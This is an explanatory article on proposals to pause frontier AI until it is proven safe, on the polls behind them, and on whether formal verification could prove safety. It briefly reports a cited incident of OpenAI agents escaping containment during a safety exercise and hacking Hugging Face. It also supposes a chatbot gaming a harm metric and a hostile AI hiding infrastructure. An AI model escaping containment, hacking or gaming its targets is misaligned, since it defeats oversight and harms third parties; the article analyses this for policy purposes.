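# Pausing frontier AI until it is proven safe: what the condition means and whether it could be met

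## What does "pause until proven safe" ask for, and who asks for it?

A "pause until proven safe" is a proposed halt to the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which would end only once somebody had shown that the work could continue safely. Campaign groups, AI scientists and a few legislators have put forward versions of it since 2023. Some would stop the training of large models, others would stop only attempts to build machines far cleverer than people, and one US senator would stop the construction of data centres. The proposals differ even more on what would end the halt, so whether anybody could ever meet the condition depends on the proposal.

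Frontier AI, the usual term in this debate, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. Developers produce such a system in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model performs well. Most of the proposals would pause development at this stage, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and is hard to hide. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips carry out.

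The case for a halt rests largely on the fear that developers will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and aligning it means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

In law, the burden of proof falls on whoever must produce the evidence, and who therefore loses if there is none. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Many civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a mathematical proof requires certainty. A pause until proven safe puts the burden on the developer. If nobody can tell after years of research whether a new model would be dangerous, the developer can't build it, whereas it could if a regulator had to prove the model dangerous. Supporters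 of such a pause disagree about how high the standard should be. They also disagree about the lifting condition, which is whatever must be true, or whatever a named judge must find to be true, before the pause ends.

### How a halt can end

A halt can end on a date, end when a condition is met, or have no stated end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines these options for a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power used for training. The advantage of a date is that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a date has no connection to safety, and developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend the time preparing for rapid development once it ended.

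A condition ties the end of the halt to the reason for having it, but it also invites disputes. Signatories have to agree on which risks worry them (Finke's examples range from human extinction to unemployment) and then on whether those risks have been dealt with. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the wording whatever its purpose, and people who dislike AI may try to prolong the halt after it has done its job. A halt with no end suits those who think certain levels of capability should never exist. Finke sees a danger that such a halt would stay in place after the risk has passed.

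Finke also separates a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Campaigners tend to talk as if a single condition would end a pause. Existing treaties offer them little to copy. Finke examined the exit clauses in a group of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. The clauses mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave early.

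### From six months to an open end

The demand first reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that now has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute described this simply as a six-month pause and conceded that the governance reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

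So the letter asked for a pause defined by time, but it contained most of the language of the later demand. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and systems that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were to build powerful systems only once they had good grounds for confidence in the effects, and the bigger the possible effects, the more confidence they would need. The letter did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting any of these standards. The words "at least" allowed for a longer pause, but the letter gave no condition for extending it.

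A footnote to the reasonable-doubt phrase cites in support the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". But reasonable doubt is about how sure a judge must be, while unreasonable risk is about how much danger is tolerable. An engineer can be very sure that a machine carries a small risk, or very unsure whether a machine is safe when it in fact carries no risk.

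PauseAI, a volunteer network coordinated by a non-profit, announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, in May 2023. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI distances itself from the six-month letter and asks for a pause "of indeterminate length". Its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024), is dated 9 October 2024 and was still the current version on its website in May 2026. The group wants all UN member states to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would approve new training runs and deployments. The strict rule applies to any general model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. That threshold was near the frontier in 2024, but developers have since gone well past it, so a freeze there would now also rule out new training runs that have become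 routine.

PauseAI sets different conditions on different pages for allowing such a run. Under the proposal, the agency may permit training only if the system's safety "can be guaranteed". On the page about risks, development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible", but earlier on the same page the group would wait for "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely". In the *FAQ*, the ban lasts until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control.

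A guarantee is about one system that someone is about to train. The possibility of provably safe AI is about a method, which can exist even if most developers ignore it. Consensus is about the opinion of a field, which can form without a proof, as it has among engineers who agree that airliners are safe. A field that had a proof could still argue for years about whether its assumptions hold in the real world.

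This looseness weakens one of PauseAI's own arguments. Some critics worry that a pause would give less careful companies time to catch up. PauseAI replies that the halt would last "until we can prove AI can be built safely", so nobody should end up building unsafe AI afterwards. But proving that safe AI is possible wouldn't stop a company from building unsafe AI. The reply works only if the agency keeps checking each new system after the pause. Safety would then depend on the guarantee for each system, and the general proof would be only a first step.

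PauseAI writes that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". Even a solution would not be enough without "strong democratic control" of whatever developers built. The group would still let the agency approve some larger training runs for researchers to learn from, provided the agency can assure their safety. If that also fails, PauseAI suggests that people could try to augment human intelligence by other means.

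The Future of Life Institute followed up in October 2025 with a much shorter text that set no end date. Hardin (2026) gives the wording of this Statement on Superintelligence in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories, who now number 134,015 by the institute's count, want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last at least until the work has "strong public buy-in" and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control. Signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

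The institute has a narrower target than PauseAI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so a lab could in principle keep training larger models until it came close to that level. But the condition for lifting the ban is harder to meet than it sounds. "Not lifted before" requires consensus and buy-in first, but doesn't oblige anyone to lift the ban once both exist. Scientists would also have to agree that development *will* be safe, which means predicting how companies and governments will behave as well as establishing what is technically possible.

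The signatories seem to have different tests in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped with the 2023 letter, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would by definition be a power that people "could neither understand nor control", and if he is right, scientists can never honestly reach the consensus the proposal requires.

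The Statement is a single sentence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what it might look like as a treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, and think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The ceiling is a tenth of PauseAI's and about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the ceiling. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, algorithmic progress cuts the computation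 needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

They offer four candidate conditions for lifting the restrictions, and call the details open to debate:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

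World leaders might add demands about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft treaty has "unlimited duration". Its Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, can amend it only by consensus, so either country could keep the halt in place.

None of the four conditions is a proof. The track record is closer to how people come to trust a surgeon or an airline, and outsiders can inspect it. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which the treaty forbids. Researchers could succeed for years on weaker systems and still have to argue that their success carries over to more capable ones. The plan allows for a halt of decades, partly because nobody knows how long that would take.

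### Two American bills

The demand reached the US Congress in a different form on 25 March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as bill S. 4214. Its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, but the bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

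That moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws under which the federal government reviews AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from drug regulation, and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to spread the economic gains to workers and prevent job losses. New data centres would have to not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, and would have to create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Because only Congress can meet these conditions, a company could not restart construction by proving its model safe, and Congress could end the moratorium without anyone having shown that any model is safe.

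Six months later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went further. Sanders' announcement cited a recent incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, makes clear that the ban on superintelligence is permanent. After the pause, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*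 (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

The pause in this bill is the easiest of the halts to end, because a government can hire staff and publish rules on a schedule. How much development could then resume depends largely on how the bill defines superintelligence, which it would ban permanently. The sponsors' summary defines it as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is a far lower bar than outperforming all humans at most tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the frontier models of 2026 already meet it. On that reading,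 the permanent ban would prohibit much of what the end of the pause was supposed to allow. The Fortune article describes the definition as a system that *exceeds* human cognitive ability, in which case the ban would cover fewer systems.

### The conditions side by side

| Proposal | What somebody must show | About what | How surely | Who judges | If nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter, Future of Life Institute | Nothing: the minimum is six months | Safety protocols, which experts write during the pause | "Beyond a reasonable doubt", for systems that follow the protocols | Independent outside experts audit the protocols | Labs may resume after six months |
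| PauseAI | Safety and democratic control | One system, a method or the field, depending on the page | "Guaranteed", "provably safe" or "broad consensus" | An international agency approves training runs | Nobody ever trains such systems |
| Statement on Superintelligence, in Hardin | That development will be safe and controllable, and has public backing | Superintelligence as a whole | "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong" buy-in | Scientists and the public, through no named body | The prohibition stays |
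| Scher and colleagues | An alignment track record, working methods, misuse controls and a monitored project | The field and its institutions | Years of success and an "established consensus" | The United States and China, by consensus | The treaty runs on without an expiry date |
| S. 4214 | That Congress has passed the required laws | Legislation, which then covers each product | "Safe and effective", with no figure | Congress, then a federal reviewer | Construction waits for Congress |
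| Pause in the bill of Sanders and Casar | That a regulator has rules and a review process | An institution | No standard of safety for ending the pause | No named judge in the summary | The pause lasts until the regulator is ready |
| Superintelligence ban in the same bill | Nothing would suffice | Does not apply | Does not apply | Congress, if it repealed the law | The ban is permanent |

PauseAI alone makes literal proof a condition, and only on some of its pages. The Statement and Scher and colleagues both rely on expert judgement, which leaves open how to measure a consensus. Sanders' bills leave the decision to officials who are not yet in place and who would have to set the standard of proof, which the bills do not specify.

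### What the polls asked

The Statement came out alongside a poll, and one figure from it has been widely quoted. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% of US adults agreed that superintelligence shouldn't go ahead until it is "provably safe and controllable". In its press release, the institute likewise attributed the whole 64% to the view that development should wait for scientific agreement on safety.

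The 64% figure in Bryson Gillette's poll report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), combines two answers about "Superhuman AI". One was that nobody should ever develop it, and the other was that developers should do so only after confirming that it "can be controlled and made safe". Bryson Gillette labelled the combined group "not bought in", and classed another 16% as "ambiguous" and 16% as "bought in". The permissive answers were development through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible. The poll covered 2,000 adults, who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first read a description of Superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It said that many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks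 while proponents expect enormous benefits.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split: 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation. Fortune therefore attributed to nearly two-thirds a condition that only about one-third had chosen, and "confirming" had become the stronger "provably". Together, the two groups make up the 64% who opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, but the 30% who said never would not accept it even if it were proved safe. That matters for the Statement's demand for public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both answers in its highlights. It also reports that the conditional answer was more popular for expert-level AI, with 40% wanting to wait for proof of safety and control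 and 17% saying never.

When the same survey asked about various approaches to AI development, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe, a figure easily confused with the survey's other 64%. On the same question, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support several approaches, and many must have supported both of these, even though a pause and slow development are different policies. Among adults who knew least about current AI, the immediate pause had the second-highest support, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. Some of them probably agreed with whatever approach they were asked about.

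A later poll, conducted for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), came much closer to the Statement's wording. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. One item proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Of those polled, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 24% were not sure, 7% disagreed somewhat and 2% disagreed strongly. There was no "never" option, so people who want a permanent ban had little choice but to agree, or to disagree because the proposal was too weak rather than too strict. The item also followed a string of questions about keeping humans in charge, which may have made people more likely to agree. Even so, voters supported the conditional ban less strongly than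 the items around it. For example, 69% agreed strongly that powerful AI must have a mechanism that lets human operators shut it down promptly, and only 14% were unsure.

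## Could a mathematical proof show that an AI system is safe?

PauseAI's demand uses the phrase "provably safe AI", which in its technical sense means AI for which somebody has derived a stated safety property mathematically from stated assumptions. The usual method is formal verification. Engineers write down exactly what a system must do (the specification) and then prove that the system does it, in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. Chip makers have relied on such methods since about 2000. People who want a pause are worried about whether a very capable AI will seriously harm anyone. Safety in that sense is much less clearly defined than the correct behavior of a chip, and researchers disagree about whether formal verification can establish it.

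### What a proof of safety consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of the approach. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both back the Statement on Superintelligence, and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper bases a guarantee on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, as long as the world behaves like the model, the AI stays within the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability that it does not.

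For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, the weather and the car's own parts, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The verifier would have to show that the car follows the rules in every situation the model allows. Because the model could be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the car also check for signs that the model's assumptions have failed, and if so switch to a simpler backup system with fewer rules.

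They calculate how a proof's guarantee weakens over time if the model it relies on can be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that an AI obeys its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI will then obey in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000, even if the proof is flawless.

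*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes how proofs might control AI in practice. AI would write programs that come with proofs of their own compliance, known as proof-carrying code, and chips would run only programs with valid proofs. The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a 300-line Python program can check any proof in Metamath, an established proof language. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, provided that AI didn't help write the checker.

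Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the verified programs would generally not be neural networks, which they thought "far too messy". A network would learn a skill, and other tools would extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small network trained to add numbers. His group's software automatically converted it into Python code, and the group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the network's training data. He called this a toy example, and frontier models are still neural networks.

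Other researchers have tried to verify what an AI agent plans to do rather than the network itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 such studies, found that only run-time monitoring, in which a checker inspects actions while the agent works, had reached production use. Monitoring gives guarantees about the agent's next step or next few steps.

### A proof about two units

A very small network shows both how such proofs work and why they become expensive. It has one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two units. Its output is

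y = relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − 2x),

where relu replaces a negative value by 0 and leaves other values alone. The output is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 1 at x = 1. So the true maximum is 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.

One way to try to prove this with little computation is to bound each unit separately. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1, and so does the second. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to establish the specification, because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x, which prevents them from reaching their maximum together.

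A verifier can do better by splitting the inputs at x = 0.5. Below that point, 2x − 1 is negative, so the first unit outputs 0 and y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. Above it, the second unit outputs 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is also at most 1. At 0.5, y is 0. Together, these cases prove that y ≤ 1.

Each unit either passes its value on or outputs 0, so each additional unit can double the number of cases. Two units allow up to four combinations (though only two occur in this network, one on each side of 0.5), ten units allow up to 1,024, and 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, so they often do far less work than the maximum. But there is no guarantee that this will hold for a network with billions of parameters.

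The example also contains a world model, which is the assumption that x lies between 0 and 1. If x comes from a faulty sensor that reports 1.5, the output is 2. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this case because its assumption is false. The proof also can't establish that an output of 1 is harmless. If y sets the dose of a drug, a pharmacologist has to decide whether a dose of 1 is safe.

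Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough against a clever enough adversary. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a malicious AI may find it. This is sound for the computer itself. But engineers can rarely know that no proof exists. Usually they just haven't found one, like someone who stopped at y ≤ 2 in the example and so failed to prove a true statement. A pause until proven safe would still stop a developer in that position.

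### What AI did to the cost of proof in 2026

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was reason enough to doubt that AI systems could be proven safe. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. They hoped AI would take over this work, and it now does much of it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved on paper in 1995. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A community of mathematicians had been working towards the same goal since 2024. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that an AI's mistakes along the way don't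 much matter, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

In October 2026 the same ability was applied to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). All the libraries were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

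*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains how the researchers turned existing tests, which try a program on many inputs, into specifications covering every input up to a certain size. Claude then proved that no such input would make the program fail. The proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions took about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

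EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open chip design. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component of a guarantee by how much safety it would give. Anthropic's proofs would score about 9 out of 10 for the verifier, since they are sound but far too long for a person to read. They would score about 3 out of 7 for the specification, the grade for "limited safety properties" that are fairly easy to express formally. The absence of crashes is an uncontroversial requirement and easy to state, but a banking program can pay the wrong person without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without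 general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification firm, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. It took 13 million lines to prove, but the theorem fits on one: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what that means, and they need no model of the physical world to check it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do no serious harm.

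### Writing down "does no serious harm"

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider several ways to specify this requirement and find problems with all of them. Whether advice is harmful depends on the circumstances of whoever follows it, so a direct definition needs a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

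The specification could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of users who end up in hospital, but a chatbot could lower that number by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at pursuing targets. Researchers have also tried to learn the specification from human choices, but many different sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

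AI might also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to propose them, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof built on them can give false assurance. A proof checker can't catch this mistake, because it compares the program only with the specification, not with what the person meant. In an experiment the survey describes, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

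The world model has a similar problem with people, because nobody can predict precisely what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead contain a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier show that the specification holds for each of them. This works well for a lift, which must keep its doors shut between floors whichever buttons people press, but badly for an AI that answers questions, because a person might use a true and useful answer to hurt somebody. The safety property is false if the model includes that possibility, and if the model leaves it out, the proof rests on a guess about human behaviour.

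They reply to pessimists that an AI could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a verifier has to cover every plan an attacker might use, and the attacker needs only one that works. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI under examination, in a form no human can audit.

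### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some writers think it is impossible in principle to prove an AI safe, and one result they cite is Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a particular behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a launch command. Given any program P that cannot send the command itself, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends the command if P finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that could check its safety would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

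This rules out a single checker that always answers and is right about every program. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and proofs about particular programs. If a program's only instruction is to print "hello", anybody can prove that it never sends the launch command. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network of fixed size that runs once on an input of limited length, because somebody could in principle try every input. The obstacle for such a network is the number of cases, as in the relu example. The theorem matters more for agents that can run indefinitely with ever more memory.

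In a related result, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that if a gatekeeper for AI agents uses a fixed set of rules and never approves an unsafe program, it must also fail to approve some safe ones. A regulator could accept this limitation, because developers whose safe systems were not approved could try to redesign them in a form that the rules cover.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a much stronger claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Even if somebody could build a safe system, he writes, "proving it as such would still be impossible". If he is right, nobody could meet PauseAI's condition, and the pause would be permanent. He supports his claim by quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AI would keep to its original goals. Goertzel adds that a revision of physics could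 make such a proof irrelevant. The same passage includes the intuition that once systems become extremely complex, proving anything non-trivial about them is "most likely impossible".

These doubts are informed but unproven. Goertzel's point about physics is a warning that the world model may be wrong, which is a risk for every proof about the real world. The intuition about complexity has looked weaker since October 2026. Claude proved a non-trivial property, that the code never crashes, for existing libraries not designed for verification, although these are far simpler than a frontier model.

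In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt treats Yampolskiy's argument as settled and calls for a pause in frontier development. He objects that any solution will be only probabilistic and a superintelligence would exploit its smallest flaw. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told him that the real world offers no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough". Yampolskiy told him that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Yampolskiy's estimate is very low, but any chance above zero is inconsistent with a proof that controllable AI is impossible.

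### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects to the programme on practical grounds, because proofs are about symbols and the threats are in the physical world. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By the analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths.

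Proofs about biology would be harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine an AI for biochemical design that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Dickson argues that proving this about a new virus would require simulating the virus in a human body over years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data to start such a simulation don't exist either. Google's scientists needed years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds also raises this objection about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

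Dickson also asks how anybody would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A laboratory can't easily confirm that its DNA synthesiser exactly matches the verified design, and a chatbot's user can't tell which model is answering. Proofs would therefore need continuous physical inspection, which he doubts that AI companies would accept. They might have to accept it under a treaty with inspectors, of the kind PauseAI wants. The objection is therefore weaker when proof is a condition for ending a pause than when it is a guarantee to customers.

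One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated body. This is a fair defence of that proposal, but not of the phrase "provably safe for humans" or of another passage that Dickson quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires the risk from a given DNA sequence to stay below a set bound.

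Steve Omohundro replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. He wrote that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start. This is the right response to the objection from Rice's theorem. He also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Other commenters doubted that anybody could derive something like the freezing of water from those laws without relying on experiments at every stage. Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which has held up well.

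A commenter who likes proof-carrying code pointed to a limit on proofs that applies even inside computers. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists a large class of attacks. But a program might also set off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent requests. To write a specification that rules this out, the programmer would need to know every way the rest of the world can break.

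Another participant asked Omohundro whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was concerned with infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography that resists attack and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. The questioner objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in hiding, and Omohundro conceded that this problem was "potentially huge". His narrower goal is much more defensible than the claim in the 2023 paper's subtitle that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), but it leaves out most of what a campaigner would hope to hear. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with modelling and specification, and the 2026 results fit that prediction.

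### Which properties could developers prove?

| Property | What the proof has to assume | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| A program does not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes | The real chip and operating system match the model | Claude proved it for 239 entry points |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The hardware is sound and nobody has stolen the credentials | Easy to specify, hard to prove for whole systems |
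| A DNA synthesiser will not make listed pathogens | The list is complete and nobody has altered the machine | Proposed |
| An AI chip stops working outside a set area or after a set date | Nobody can tamper with the chip or deceive its sensors | Proposed |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | A model of its users and of what follows from their actions | No agreed specification |
| An AI does not drive humanity extinct | A model of the world, including other AI systems | Tegmark and Omohundro put off specifying it |

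Proofs of the first four properties would be useful during a pause. Secure computers would make it harder to steal a dangerous model, and chips with provable limits would make the pause easier to enforce. But a developer could prove all four and still not know whether its AI was safe. On any natural reading, PauseAI is demanding proof of the last two properties.

A developer could also limit what an AI can do so that its safety is easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add to a library of checked facts. It has so few possible effects that writing a safety specification for it looks feasible, and a pause could exempt systems like it. It would not replace a general assistant, though, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified software would be uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI.

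Finke has tried to turn this kind of research into a condition for relaxing a halt. A council of experts could list open problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and the limits would loosen once researchers had solved them. For provable guarantees, the test might be whether Tegmark and Omohundro's whole toolkit works for a class of AI systems that would yield a good part of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. This test is demanding, and many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable, but people could tell whether someone had met it.

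In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". Either a proof or a well-supported estimate of risk would meet that standard. Anyone who insists on proof has to specify the property to be proved and the assumptions behind it. Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". If a treaty required only that AI be "provably safe", a company could try to comply by proving that its model never crashes.

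## Could testing and a structured safety argument show it instead?

An airliner's makers test it and explain in writing why the test results, design and maintenance rules together justify carrying passengers. This is not a mathematical proof of safety, but most calls for a pause would accept something similar for AI, since a scientific consensus or a track record has to rest on observations. Finke notes that how to tell when safety research has lowered the risk enough to resume is still an open problem. Testing is the obvious place to start, though simple arithmetic shows some of its limits.

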